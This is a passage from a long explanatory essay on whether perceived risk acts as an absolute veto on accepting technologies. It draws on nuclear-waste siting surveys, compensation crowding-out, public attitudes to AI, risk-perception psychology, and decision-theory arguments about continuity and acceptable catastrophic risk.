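In the early 1990s, Wolfenschiessen, a village in central Switzerland, was a possible site for a repository for low- and medium-level radioactive waste. Shortly before a referendum, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents and published the results in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). They asked whether residents would vote for the repository at a town meeting, supposing that federal experts had examined the proposal and parliament had chosen their village. Of those surveyed, 50.8 per cent said yes, although people generally thought the repository could be dangerous and would lower the value of their homes, according to Marginal Revolution's *When are people OK with nuclear waste?* (2013).

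The interviewers then asked again, adding that parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum out of taxes. They quoted $2,175 to some people and $4,350 or $6,525 to others. Support fell to 24.6 per cent, and the size of the offer made no difference. When the interviewers raised the offer to as much as $8,700 for those who had declined, only one person changed their mind. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a summary of the research, also reports a second survey of 206 residents, in which support fell from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent.

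In Wolfenschiessen, about 155 people would have accepted the waste repository without payment, and about 75 would have accepted it with payment. At least 80 people therefore withdrew their support when offered money.

This result is a problem for the strict test, which assumes that a larger benefit leaves the rest of the offer unchanged. Money evidently changed something else. A researcher who had asked only about the paid version would have found about 230 people refusing at every sum, and might have concluded that the risk was a dealbreaker for three quarters of the village. She would have been wrong about at least 80 of them, because the risk was a dealbreaker for at most the 150 or so who did not accept the repository even without payment.

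### Why an offer of money might lose support

Support fell when residents were offered money. The offer should have raised support if they were weighing risk against benefit, and made no difference if they had already ruled the technology out because of its risk.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's explanation was crowding out, in which a payment undermines people's other reasons for doing something. Switzerland had to put its waste somewhere, and many residents may have thought it their duty to accept the waste. Once parliament offered to pay, they judged the offer as a deal and decided it wasn't a good one. Residents may also have seen the money as a bribe. Someone with a protected value, who thinks her neighbours' safety should never be for sale, may find the offer insulting however large it is.

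Alternatively, residents may have taken the money as a sign of danger, reasoning that nobody pays thousands of dollars a year to get rid of something harmless. The offer would then have raised the risk they perceived as well as the benefit, so they could have refused while still weighing risk against benefit. If it raised their estimate of the risk past a cut-off, it would have triggered a veto that the same proposal without payment had not.

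If people had taken the size of the payment as a sign of danger, larger offers should have reduced support, but support was about the same at every level. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee also asked residents whether they saw a link between the size of the payment and the risk, and only about 6 per cent did. This evidence weakens the danger explanation but doesn't rule it out, because being offered any payment at all might worry people.

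A large randomised experiment in Germany found a similar effect with new power lines. Payments to individuals made people less willing to accept a line nearby, while payments to the community had no effect. Both kinds of payment should signal danger, so the difference fits somewhat better with the explanations that people see individual payments as bribes or that such payments crowd out a sense of duty. The experiment also suggests that payments can reduce acceptance of hazards much more familiar than nuclear waste.

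In *Fair siting procedures*, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1996) found that Swiss residents' willingness to accept a waste repository depended largely on its expected economic effects and on their estimates of the risk, and that a fair procedure for choosing the site made them more willing. In the earlier *Panik, Protest und Paralyse*, Oberholzer-Gee, Frey and colleagues (1995) put more emphasis on fairness and found that auctions were unpopular. An auction could send the waste to a community poor enough to take it for the least money, and residents might object to that even if they thought the repository was worth having.

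Switzerland still has no repository. Nagra, the organisation planning one, expects a decision on the licences in 2031 (*When will the repository be constructed?*), and voters will make the final decision if anyone calls a referendum.

### Rebates in Nevada

The US government planned to bury its most radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. For *Public Attitudes Toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (1990), Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues surveyed 1,001 people in the state and 1,201 across the country. They asked about annual rebates of $1,000, $3,000 or $5,000 for 20 years. Even the largest rebate, worth $100,000 in total, did not significantly reduce opposition to a local repository.

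In Nevada, offering rebates did not clearly reduce support for the repository the way compensation had in Switzerland, perhaps because there was less support to lose. In the *1991 Nevada Survey*, 80.2 per cent of respondents voted against the repository in a hypothetical referendum and only 15.4 per cent voted for it. The rebates may also have won over about as many people as they put off.

Such steady opposition looks like a veto, but it may have another explanation. Nevadans' willingness to accept the repository depended especially on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was, and a rebate goes to the people who live in Nevada now. A resident who worried about her great-grandchildren might have been willing to trade risk against benefit, but rejected the offer because it gave nothing to the people who would bear the risk.

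In a 2004 survey of 402 Nevadans, described in the Las Vegas Sun's *Survey*, 69 per cent also did not trust the Energy Department to honour an agreement on benefits. Residents who felt this way may have seen little extra benefit in a larger offer, like the factory worker who doubted each promise about the robot's output. Distrust also made the repository seem more dangerous, since Kunreuther and colleagues found that perceived risk depended partly on trust in the department to run it safely. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, Slovic, Flynn and Layman attributed some of this distrust to the mishandling of waste at military weapons plants and did not expect it to fade quickly.

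A sizeable minority of Nevadans would have made a deal. In a 2002 survey of 404 residents, 31 per cent wanted the state to stop fighting the repository and negotiate, while 65 per cent wanted it to keep fighting (EHS Today, *Nevadans Want State to Continue Fight against Nuclear Repository*, 2002). In other polls, no more than about a third favoured a deal, whether the offer was a tax credit of $2,000 or $5,000, $50 million a year for the state, or money for schools and infrastructure. Eric Herzik, a professor at the University of Nevada, Reno, told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that people "can't be bought", but added that "they may not know what their price is". Even those who favoured a deal may not have found the repository acceptable, since some may have thought that it was coming anyway and that the state might as well be paid for it.

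Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that the government should convince people that the risks were minimal before it mentioned compensation, for instance by adopting strict federal standards and giving local people some control over the repository. This advice would suit residents who follow a conjunctive rule, but it would also suit those who give risk a very large weight.

Promises of safety can also reduce support for a facility. Jenkins-Smith and Kunreuther (2001), in *Mitigation and Benefits Measures as Policy Tools for Siting Potentially Hazardous Facilities*, interviewed 1,234 Americans by telephone about a landfill, a prison, an incinerator or a nuclear waste repository. They described safety measures and benefits one after another and recorded who changed their mind. Some measures that looked reassuring lacked credibility and made people less willing to accept the facility. The same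 package could also win more or less support depending on whether people heard about safety or benefits first. A fixed cut-off on risk would not produce this order effect unless the order changed how risky the facility seemed.

### Communities that took the deal

Compensation has worked better for facilities that people fear less. Kunreuther and Easterling's (1996) review, *The Role of Compensation in Siting Hazardous Facilities*, concluded that compensation can win acceptance for landfills and prisons, but has serious limits when the public considers a facility particularly risky or doubts its legitimacy, as with nuclear waste.

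Massachusetts, for example, offered a royalty of one dollar per ton to any community that would host a regional waste-processing plant. The town of Haverhill agreed at first, but its council withdrew after meeting opposition. North Andover then approved the plant almost unanimously at a town meeting and was awarded the site in 1977. Unlike the people in the surveys, its residents were voting on a plant they would have to live with.

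Some successful offers compensated for a specific harm instead of paying people. In Wyoming, environmental opponents had stopped work on the Gray Rocks coal plant. They settled their lawsuit when the utility agreed to a $7.5 million trust fund to protect a stretch of the Platte River where migratory birds live. In Wilhelmshaven, the West German government subsidised a recreational facility because a liquefied natural gas plant threatened the tourist trade. Jenkins-Smith and Kunreuther likewise concluded that successful packages would address whatever worried people about the facility. Someone who refuses cash for damage to one stretch of a river may accept the protection of another, and a researcher who offered only cash would wrongly conclude that no benefit could change her mind.

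A heavy weight on risk could explain the contrast between landfills and nuclear waste without any cut-off between the two. Other differences could also contribute, since nuclear waste raises more distrust and more concern about future generations, and the sites were chosen in different ways.

### Using AI without trusting it

Many people accept uses of AI that they say they distrust. Sarah Kreps and colleagues called this a "trust paradox" in a 2023 paper in *PLOS One*. In their experiments, Americans judged AI in armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation. Support for using the technology exceeded trust in it, most clearly for police surveillance. Several beliefs helped explain the gap, including that later versions would be more trustworthy and that the benefits outweighed the risks. Weighing benefits against risks is ordinary compensatory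 judgement, so people who support AI for that reason may not be acting paradoxically.

That study measured support, but a 2025 survey across 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG also covered use. It found that 66 per cent of people used AI regularly and only 46 per cent were willing to trust it, so at least 20 per cent used it regularly without being willing to trust it.

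*U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults, 59.4 per cent agreed at least somewhat that using AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that should never be crossed, while 61.2 per cent supported AI research. By the same arithmetic, at least a fifth of the sample must have held both views. This is another reason to be careful with absolute statements, since someone who means that a boundary should never be crossed ought not to support research they expect to cross it.

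They came close to asking about a dealbreaker when they asked whether it is wrong to create AI "regardless of the potential benefits". Of the respondents, 26.5 per cent agreed at least somewhat and 49.5 per cent disagreed. Unlike the earlier question about GM food, this one doesn't specify minor risks, so someone like the factory worker could agree with it. AI was placed in the top two categories of risk to society by 48.6 per cent of the sample. Even if everyone who agreed with the statement came from that group, 45 per cent of the group, or 22 per cent of the sample, would still not have agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits.

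In China, people who see more risk in AI are slightly more accepting of it. Ding, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Risk Reduction*, analysed face-to-face interviews in which 6,617 adults rated the acceptability of 11 uses of AI from 1 to 7. After controlling for trust and knowledge of AI, they found that acceptance rose with both perceived benefit (coefficient 0.30) and perceived risk (0.06). People who are more open to AI may pay more attention to both its dangers and its advantages.

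The risk questions covered broad harms such as job losses and invasions of privacy, but the acceptance questions were about particular products. A woman who fears for her job may still want a robot to clean her floors. The researchers also averaged each person's answers across all 11 uses, which would hide a firm refusal of any one of them. Acceptance averaged 5.66 for household robots and 3.96 for virtual companions. The result is therefore good evidence that a general worry about AI doesn't make most people reject it, but poor evidence on whether anyone would refuse a particular use whatever its benefits.

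### Small offers and unavoidable technologies

The sums that Nevadans were actually offered were far below the rebates in the surveys, so a person could refuse them as too small without being opposed to nuclear waste at any price. Diane Farsetta, writing for the website PR Watch, describes an offer from the nuclear industry of $25 million a year, or about $10 per resident. A newspaper she cites compared this with the more than $1,100 that each Alaskan received that year from the state's oil fund. Gigafact (2023) found no evidence for the claim that the federal government once offered Nevada billions of dollars. Nye County, where the mountain is, did receive $11.25 million in 2007 for the property value of the project.

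People's use of a technology is just as hard to interpret, because they often have little choice. An employer may require staff to use an AI system, or a company may build one into software that its customers already depend on. Someone who uses it under those conditions prefers it to losing her job or changing her software, but that does not necessarily mean she finds its risks acceptable. As with the ELECTRE veto, the result depends heavily on the alternative.

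Refusing to use AI also does little to reduce the risks that worry people most. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, twice as many people saw a high risk to society (48.6 per cent) as to themselves (24.1 per cent). If a man who thinks AI endangers society gives up his chatbot, he loses its benefits and society remains in almost exactly the same danger. He could use it every day and vote to ban it without contradicting himself. The residents of Wolfenschiessen, by contrast, could have kept the repository out of their village by a majority vote.

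## The conditions under which risk overrides benefit

Compensation has persuaded communities to accept landfills and prisons more easily than proposed nuclear waste sites, so people's willingness to accept a risk in exchange for benefits seems to depend on the risk. Psychologists have proposed several conditions that make people reluctant to accept this exchange. Each condition might lead people to give risk more weight, give benefits less weight when risk is high, or reject the technology whatever its benefits, and most of the studies can't show which.

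### Dread and lack of control

Nuclear waste is a clear example of what Slovic calls dread risk. In *Perception of risk* (1987) and related work, he used the term for hazards that provoke gut-level fear and could kill many people at once. People also feel unable to control these hazards and think the danger falls on some people while others benefit.

Dread might make people refuse benefits because they see no way to limit or undo the harm. A company can unplug a robot that turns out to be more dangerous than promised, but it can't easily remove radioactive waste from a village's groundwater. Irreversibility is the least tested part of this explanation. Fox-Glassman and Weber had people rate 30 hazards on nine features, but reversibility was not one of them.

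In their survey, each extra point on a combined dread score was associated with about 4.4 more points of perceived risk. Dread did not reliably predict how much risk people would accept, and the estimated effect was towards accepting more. This is only weak evidence that dread makes no difference to acceptance, because the researchers calculated acceptable risk from perceived risk, so a hazard that seems more dangerous starts with a higher figure for acceptable risk.

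Comparing two of the hazards is more informative. The last row comes from the participants who had judged risks.

| | Commercial aviation | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Dread (7 = most) | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Catastrophic (7 = most) | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Control (1 = none) | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Involuntary (7 = most) | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| Perceived benefit | 51 | 58 |
| Change needed in risk | Could be 1.4 times riskier | Should be 2.5 times safer |

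Participants considered flying as catastrophic as nuclear power and almost as hard to control, and it had the second-highest dread score of all 30 items. Yet on average they would have accepted somewhat more risk from it. These features are therefore not enough to make most people rule out a technology, although the averages may hide some who refuse to fly. The two hazards differ most in whether people choose the risk. Passengers buy a ticket and get a trip in return, while people who live near a reactor may have had no say. Comparing two items can't establish that this is why participants judged them differently.

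### Vivid harms and neglected probabilities

Some people may refuse a tiny risk because they picture the harm and forget how unlikely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that strong emotions draw attention to the worst case and away from its likelihood. If he is right, cutting the chance of a crushed hand from one in a thousand to one in a million might win over few frightened workers.

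Sunstein thinks that large differences in probability often affect people's decisions, though less than they should. He also thinks that people pay more attention to probability when they can see what they give up by being cautious. For example, he cites a study in which frequent travellers were less willing to pay or queue to reduce a small risk of an airline disaster.

Sunstein relied partly on experiments by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. In one, people said what they would pay to avoid a possible $20 penalty or a possible electric shock. The median payment to avoid the penalty rose from $1 at a probability of 1 per cent to $18 at 99 per cent. Probability made much less difference to what people would pay to avoid the shock.

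In another of their experiments, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Only 35 per cent chose the kiss when both prizes were certain, but 70 per cent chose it when there was a 1 per cent chance of winning either. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 people and did not reproduce this result. In that study, 51 per cent chose the kiss when it was certain and 47 per cent when it was unlikely.

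Experiments with real unpleasant outcomes have also produced conflicting results. In *Money does not stink*, people were less sensitive to probability when they gambled with bad smells than with matching sums of money. But when Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007) gave people electric shocks in *A shocking experiment*, the participants weighted probabilities much as people had in earlier studies.

Choices between medicines provide better evidence. In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) asked students in Basel how much extra they would pay for a drug without a particular side effect. The students then chose between drugs that might cause different side effects, and between gambles in which they might lose the sums they had named.

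Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia, and must choose between a drug with a 15 per cent chance of causing fever and one with a 10 per cent chance of causing insomnia. If she multiplies each sum by its probability, the risk of fever comes to 3 francs and the risk of insomnia to 2.50, so she should risk insomnia. If she compares only the side effects, she will risk fever, because she minds it less. The second approach is a non-compensatory rule called minimax, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however likely that outcome is.

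The table shows which rule best described each student's choices. The rest were guessing or using some other rule.

| | Money | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| First study (40 students): weighed probability | 60% | 30% |
| First study: minimax | 5% | 45% |
| Third study (96 students): weighed probability | 73% | 20% |
| Third study: minimax | 21% | 76% |

In the third study, students had to click on boxes to see the information. For choices about money, they looked at outcomes and probabilities about 5.5 times each per choice. For choices about side effects, they looked at outcomes 4.5 times and probabilities 4.0 times. Many of those who followed minimax must therefore have seen the probabilities but given them little weight. Pachur and colleagues found that a compensatory model in which probability counted for less fitted the side-effect choices about as well as minimax, so the students may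 have discounted probability without ignoring it.

Vivid benefits can also lead people to ignore probability. When 80 students in the second study chose between chances of winning hotel extras such as a sea view, 39 per cent seemed to ignore probability, compared with 4 per cent when they chose between matching sums of money. A worker who pictures going home without back pain may also pay little attention to how likely that is.

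These experiments show that a low probability may fail to make up for a nasty side effect, but they did not test whether a benefit can fail to make up for a risk. The drugs differed only in their side effects, so the students could not turn down a more effective drug because of its risks.

Fuławka, Hertwig and Pachur came closer to testing for a veto in *COVID-19 vaccine refusal is driven by deliberate ignorance and cognitive distortions* (2024). They asked 1,200 Americans whether they would accept each of eight real vaccines, which differed in effectiveness and side effects. Participants could uncover facts about each vaccine before deciding. People who looked at an extreme side effect, such as blood clots, without checking its probability were much more likely to refuse. People who did the same with a mild side effect, such as tiredness, were more likely to accept, perhaps because they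 did not learn how common it was.

Failing to check the probability of a side effect can't explain most of the refusals. Participants who opposed Covid-19 vaccination left it unchecked in only 15 per cent of their decisions, but the researchers' model suggests that they also disregarded probabilities they had seen. Some may also have skipped the probability because they had already decided to refuse.

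Of the 365 opponents, 226 (62 per cent) refused all eight vaccines. This apparent veto may not be due to side effects. In the fitted model, most opponents had such a strong general tendency to refuse that a vaccine's properties rarely made acceptance likely. Fuławka and colleagues suggest that this tendency may come from distrust of government, science or doctors. A safer vaccine would do little to persuade someone who doesn't believe the safety figures. However, almost 30 per cent of the opponents would have taken a vaccine made by the Indian company Bharat Biotech.

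People may also sort risks into "safe" and "unsafe", which would work like a cut-off. In research on insurance that Sunstein describes, people would pay little or nothing to insure against a loss if its probability was below some threshold, but much more than the expected loss if it was above. People also value cutting a risk from 1 per cent to zero more than cutting it from 4 to 3 per cent. A developer's safety improvements might therefore gain little support until one moved the product into the "safe" category. But even people who considered a risk unsafe named a price for insurance, so they were still trading money against risk.

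### Bad features that outweigh good ones

In 2001 Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman described several ways in which bad things affect people more than good ones. In one of these, negativity dominance, people judge a mixture of good and bad to be worse than the sum of its parts.

Suppose the factory worker rates the robot's usefulness at +3 and its danger at −3 when she considers each separately. If she adds the two ratings, the robot scores zero. With negativity dominance, it might score −1. If she instead gave danger a heavier weight, she might rate the danger alone at −4, and ordinary addition would give −1. Birnbaum's configural weighting can produce negativity dominance. If the two features have equal weight, their average is zero, and adding his estimate for vaccines (−0.21) multiplied by the six-point gap gives a score of about −1.3.

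In *The paradox of technology*, Frank, Chrysochou and Mitkidis (2023) compared how good and bad features affect people's willingness to adopt new technologies. In three studies with 1,309 participants, bad features consistently had the larger effect, both on what people said they would do and, in the third study, on what they chose. The researchers attributed the difference to perceived risk and its effect on trust in the technology.

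A heavier weight on bad features is enough to explain this result. To establish negativity dominance, researchers would have to compare people's ratings of the combination with their ratings of the good and bad features on their own.

The vaccine study by Fuławka and colleagues shows that people can give a risk much more weight than a benefit and still accept the technology. Among participants who supported vaccination or were neutral, a side effect they rated as extremely bad had about four times as much influence as a benefit they rated as extremely good. Even so, 88 per cent of the neutral participants accepted at least one vaccine.

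### High stakes and threats to the self

People may be less willing to accept a risk in exchange for benefits when a bad outcome would change their lives. *Navigating uncertainty* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2024) tested this in four studies of AI advice with almost 4,000 consumers and found that people were less willing to rely on an AI agent when the stakes were higher. The paper attributes this to self-threat, roughly the feeling that a decision endangers your well-being or sense of who you are.

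Higher stakes can increase the benefit of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice. Suppose an AI system picks the right treatment for 90 per cent of patients and a doctor picks it for 85 per cent. The AI's advantage matters little for a mild rash and a great deal for cancer, so people who cared only about accuracy should be keener to use it for cancer. People who are less keen to use it for cancer may doubt that the AI is more accurate, or they may mind a machine's mistakes more than a doctor's. Either explanation is consistent with an additive model.

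To test for a veto, researchers could keep the stakes high and increase the AI's accuracy until it far exceeded any human adviser's. Frank and colleagues instead recommend combining AI with human agents. If people accept this combination, they were objecting to relying on AI alone, not to any use of it.

Ogilvie's experiments on expensive mistakes gave only weak support to the idea that high stakes stop people from letting benefits offset risks, and the survey on AI ethics in the UK and the Arab Gulf suggested the opposite.

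### Trade-offs that are painful to make

A parent who buys the safest car on the market never has to decide how much money her child's safety is worth. The consumer researchers Mary Frances Luce, James Bettman and John Payne proposed that people avoid such trade-offs because making them is distressing. In three experiments published in 1997, they found that as a decision became more upsetting, people examined more information but increasingly compared the options on one attribute at a time. Comparing cars on safety alone, or on price alone, lets people avoid weighing one against the other.

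The students in Pachur's third study also made more comparisons of this kind when the outcomes were side effects than when they were money. But they looked at less information, opening about 8.5 boxes per choice for side effects and 11.1 for money, so distress does not always make people more thorough.

Strong emotion might leave people with too little mental capacity to weigh everything. Philips, Pachur and colleagues tested this explanation in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?* by telling some of their 153 Belgian students to choose as fast as possible. If the students were already short of capacity, hurrying should have made more of them ignore probability. But about 61 per cent ignored it when choosing between side effects, whether or not they had to hurry. This result fits the idea that people can make these trade-offs but prefer not to. Philips and colleagues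 speculate that people may ignore probability to avoid regret.

People who compare options one attribute at a time don't necessarily treat any attribute as a veto. The factory worker might compare two robots on safety, then on output, and decide that the difference in output matters more. She might also avoid the trade-off by putting off the decision and keeping the old machine. Her employer could mistake the delay for a refusal to accept a robot whatever its benefits. But if she was only avoiding a painful decision, she might be content to use a robot once someone else had chosen it, whereas a person who considered the risk a dealbreaker would still object.

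### Safer alternatives and benefits to other people

A safer alternative can make a risk seem to rule out a technology, even for someone who adds up risks and benefits. The robot with a risk of 8 and a benefit of 10 scores +2 on the weighted sum, so the worker accepts it if her only alternative is no robot. If another company offers a robot with a risk of 4 and a benefit of 8, that robot scores +4. The riskier robot would need a benefit of 12 to match it, but the scale stops at 10. She will turn down the riskier robot at every benefit on the scale, though she would accept it at a benefit of 10 if the safer one were unavailable.

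The vaccine study may include some refusals of this sort. Participants who supported vaccination accepted only five of the eight vaccines on average, yet just two of the 462 refused them all. They judged the vaccines one at a time but knew that others existed, so they may have refused some because they could get a better one. They may also have had specific doubts about the vaccines they refused.

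Who gets the benefits also matters. Suppose the robot's benefits go to the company, and the worker counts them at a fifth of their value. A benefit of 10 is worth 2 to her, so with a risk of 8 the robot scores −6. Because 10 is the top of the scale, she would refuse the robot however large its benefit. If the company passed the full benefit on to her in higher pay or shorter hours, the score would return to +2. Benefit counts for less at every level of risk in this case, so it is neither a weakening interaction nor a veto on risk.

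People recognise benefits from risks they haven't chosen. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's survey, each extra point on the seven-point scale of involuntariness was associated with about 16 more points of perceived benefit to society. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that societies are more likely to impose a risky technology if it is very beneficial. But participants were rating the benefit to society, and someone who agrees that everyone needs electricity may still object to living beside the power station.

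The Nevada rebates fit this explanation because they offered nothing to future generations, but the German experiment on power lines does not clearly support it. A better test would keep the risk and the total benefit the same, change only who received the benefit, and use a benefit that did not look like a bribe.

### How strong the evidence is

The table also includes conditions from earlier sections. The second column gives the strongest conclusion that the evidence supports for each condition. The evidence does not establish a risk-based veto under any of them.

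| Condition | Effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dread, catastrophe, lack of control | Higher perceived risk | Moderate for perceived risk, weak for refusal |
| Vivid, emotional harm | Probability counts for less | Fairly strong for side effects, mixed elsewhere |
| Bad features alongside good ones | Heavier weight on the bad | Moderate |
| High stakes | Less reliance on AI | Moderate, but the type of effect is unclear |
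| Painful trade-offs | Comparison by single attributes | Moderate, but doesn't show refusal to trade |
| Safer alternative | More benefit needed | Clear in theory, little direct evidence |
| Benefits to other people | Benefit counts for less | Suggestive |
| Alarming news | Lower perceived benefit | Good for this effect, poor for a change in how people combine risk and benefit |
| Buyer's point of view | Weakening interaction | Strong for used cars, untested for risky technology |
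| Choosing from many options instead of rating them | More elimination of options | Strong for ordinary choices, untested for risky technology |
| Less expertise | Heavier weight on risk | One comparison of AI experts with the public |

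## Whether it is rational to let a risk veto a technology

Even if researchers found people with a strict veto, that would not show whether those people were making a mistake. The answer depends largely on the size of the risk. One worker might refuse any robot with a 5 per cent chance of killing her, however useful it was, while another might refuse a robot with any chance at all, even one in a trillion. The best-known arguments against vetoes are much stronger against the second worker.

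### A small enough chance of disaster

According to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, a person should multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add the results, and pick the option with the highest total. One of the theory's axioms, continuity, applies to any three outcomes where A is better than B and B is better than C. It requires that, for some probability p between 0 and 1, a rational person is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives her A with probability p and C otherwise. It is therefore rational to risk C for A if C is unlikely enough, even if A is only slightly better than B.

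This sounds absurd when C is death and A is the life she already has plus a little money. In *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson describes a common reply. A woman who drops a £5 note and notices only after crossing the street may well go back for it, even though a car could kill her on the way.

Suppose her life as it is has a utility of 1,000,000, the note adds 1, and death has a utility of 0. Going back is worthwhile if it has less than about a one-in-a-million chance of killing her. To deny continuity, she would have to refuse to go back at any chance of death above zero, however small. She would also have to stop driving to the shop for chocolate. As Stefánsson points out, people taking such risks doesn't prove that refusing them would be irrational. But it does suggest that few people veto every chance of death.

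A longer argument uses an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) discuss in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*. In the example, a series of yearly incomes falls one dollar at a time from over a million dollars to nothing. Almost anyone would think it reasonable to risk losing a dollar for a good enough chance of gaining one, but it seems unreasonable to risk losing everything for an extra dollar, however likely the gain. The table shows how likely the extra dollar would have to be for the risk to be worth taking for someone who earns $999,999 and values every dollar equally.

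| Possible loss | Chance of gaining $1 that makes up for it |
|---|---|
| $1 | 50% |
| $2 | 66.7% |
| $99 | 99% |
| $9,999 | 99.99% |
| $999,999 (everything) | 99.9999% |

Stefánsson proves that anyone who accepts the one-dollar gambles, and agrees that slightly better odds can always make up for a slightly larger loss, must also accept some gamble that risks losing everything. Each larger loss requires better odds, but the odds never have to reach certainty. The proof also assumes that someone who is indifferent between X and Y, and between Y and Z, is indifferent between X and Z.

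She can consistently keep her veto if she counts incomes below some level as ruin and refuses to let better odds make up for crossing that line. But the line gives enormous importance to a single dollar. If ruin begins below $10,000, she would accept a small chance of falling to $10,000 in exchange for a likely extra dollar, but no chance of falling to $9,999. Stefánsson allows the line to be blurred, which would make the change less abrupt.

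These examples involve tiny gains, whereas a person with a dealbreaker refuses large ones too. Stefánsson thinks someone might reasonably refuse to risk catastrophe for a marginal improvement, but finds it too extreme to refuse no matter how large the improvement is. Gustafsson (2022) defends every axiom of expected utility theory, including continuity, with money-pump arguments. These aim to show that a person who breaks an axiom can end up paying for a series of trades that leaves her where she started.

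### When small risks add up

Expected utility theory can express a veto by giving the forbidden harm an infinite negative utility. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, explains why this fails. Suppose three medicines all cure a fatal disease but have a 20 per cent, a 1 per cent and a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. A doctor should obviously give the safest one. But infinity multiplied by any of these probabilities is still infinity, so the theory rates all three as equally bad and permits the doctor to give any of them.

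In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that the difficulty goes beyond infinite numbers. He discusses moral rules that hold whatever the consequences, such as never knowingly punishing an innocent person, but his argument applies equally to a veto on a technology. Anyone with such a rule has to decide what to do when an act might break it.

Someone who lets a risk veto a technology could forbid every act with any chance of causing the harm, but almost every act has some chance of causing almost anything. Even a smoke alarm could electrocute someone. If a factory's old machine and its replacement could both crush a hand, a strict veto would rule out both keeping the old machine and replacing it. The rule could instead forbid only acts that are certain to cause the harm, but hardly any are, so it would hardly ever apply.

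The obvious compromise is to veto a technology only when its risk exceeds a threshold. Suppose a factory rejects any robot with more than a 1 per cent chance of killing someone, and is considering two useful robots for separate jobs, each with an independent 0.9 per cent chance. Each robot passes on its own, whether or not the factory installs the other. But the chance that at least one of them kills someone is about 1.8 per cent, so if the rule is applied to the pair, the factory may install either robot but not both. Huemer finds this paradoxical, since neither robot makes the other more dangerous.

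If the factory applied its limit to the total risk instead, a large enough number of very safe machines would exceed it. If one robot has a one-in-100,000 chance of killing someone, 10,000 of them together have a nearly 10 per cent chance of killing at least one person. Huemer makes the same point about criminal trials, where courts using even an extremely cautious standard of proof will convict some innocent people over millions of cases. A limit on the total risk of wrongful conviction would forbid almost any justice system in a large country.

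Another option is to limit the risk to each individual. Huemer tests this with a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by destroying one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. If the limit is a 10 per cent risk of death for each innocent person, the soldier may not shoot the man but may destroy a city, because each inhabitant has only a 10 per cent chance of dying. Most technologies pose much smaller risks, but such a limit still ignores how many people are exposed. A one-in-10,000 chance of death means an expected 0.001 deaths among ten people and 1,000 among ten million.

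Huemer's solution is to give the harm a very large but finite weight and multiply that weight by the harm's probability. A risk can then outweigh the benefits in all but extreme circumstances without being a veto.

Other philosophers think a strict priority is defensible. In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) argues that it can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. Smith builds on his proposal to score deaths and lesser harms on separate dimensions and to ignore risks below a certain size. The doctor can then choose the medicine least likely to kill, and a person can drive to a pharmacy to buy a friend painkillers.

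To stop ignored risks from adding up, Smith suggests that whether a risk can be ignored should depend on how abnormal the harm would be, not on how improbable it is. If a well-maintained robot crushes someone, something has gone wrong that needs explaining. Installing a second robot doesn't make such an accident any more normal, so the factory can install both. But an outcome can be very improbable without being abnormal. If a machine worked by killing one of its billion users at random, each death would be part of its normal operation, so on this approach even a one-in-a-billion risk would be too serious to ignore.

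### How an ordinary trade-off can produce a cut-off

A person can follow expected utility theory and still refuse a large risk whatever the benefit, if there is a limit to how much utility benefits can give her. The theory's continuity axiom requires her to accept a small enough risk for the sake of a benefit, but not to accept every risk when the benefit is large enough.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that would raise economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but would have a one-time chance of killing everyone. He calculates the largest chance that a society should accept. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a parameter called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same utility. When γ is 2, doubling today's consumption adds as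 much utility as all further increases put together.

Jones assumes that a year of life is worth six times what an average person consumes in a year, which roughly matches American figures. With γ at 2 and death at zero, life at today's level of consumption then has a utility of 6, and life with infinite consumption has a utility of 7. Ordinary growth would also make people richer, and after Jones discounts the future it brings the average to 6.5. A society that could have infinite consumption immediately should therefore accept a risk δ (delta) only if

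(1 − δ) × 7 > 6.5

The largest acceptable risk is about 7 per cent. The table lists Jones's limits for this and other cases, including some in which AI also halves the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year.

| What the AI provides | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
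| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

Suppose a society with γ at 2 were offered AI that brought ever more consumption but carried a 10 per cent risk of extinction. It would refuse however large the gain, just as it would if it had a cut-off, so by the definition used so far the risk would be a dealbreaker over that range of benefits. But the society would still be weighing the risk against the benefits. It would accept a 1 per cent risk for the same AI, and it would accept the 10 per cent risk if the AI also halved the death rate, because extra years of life keep their value better than extra consumption does.

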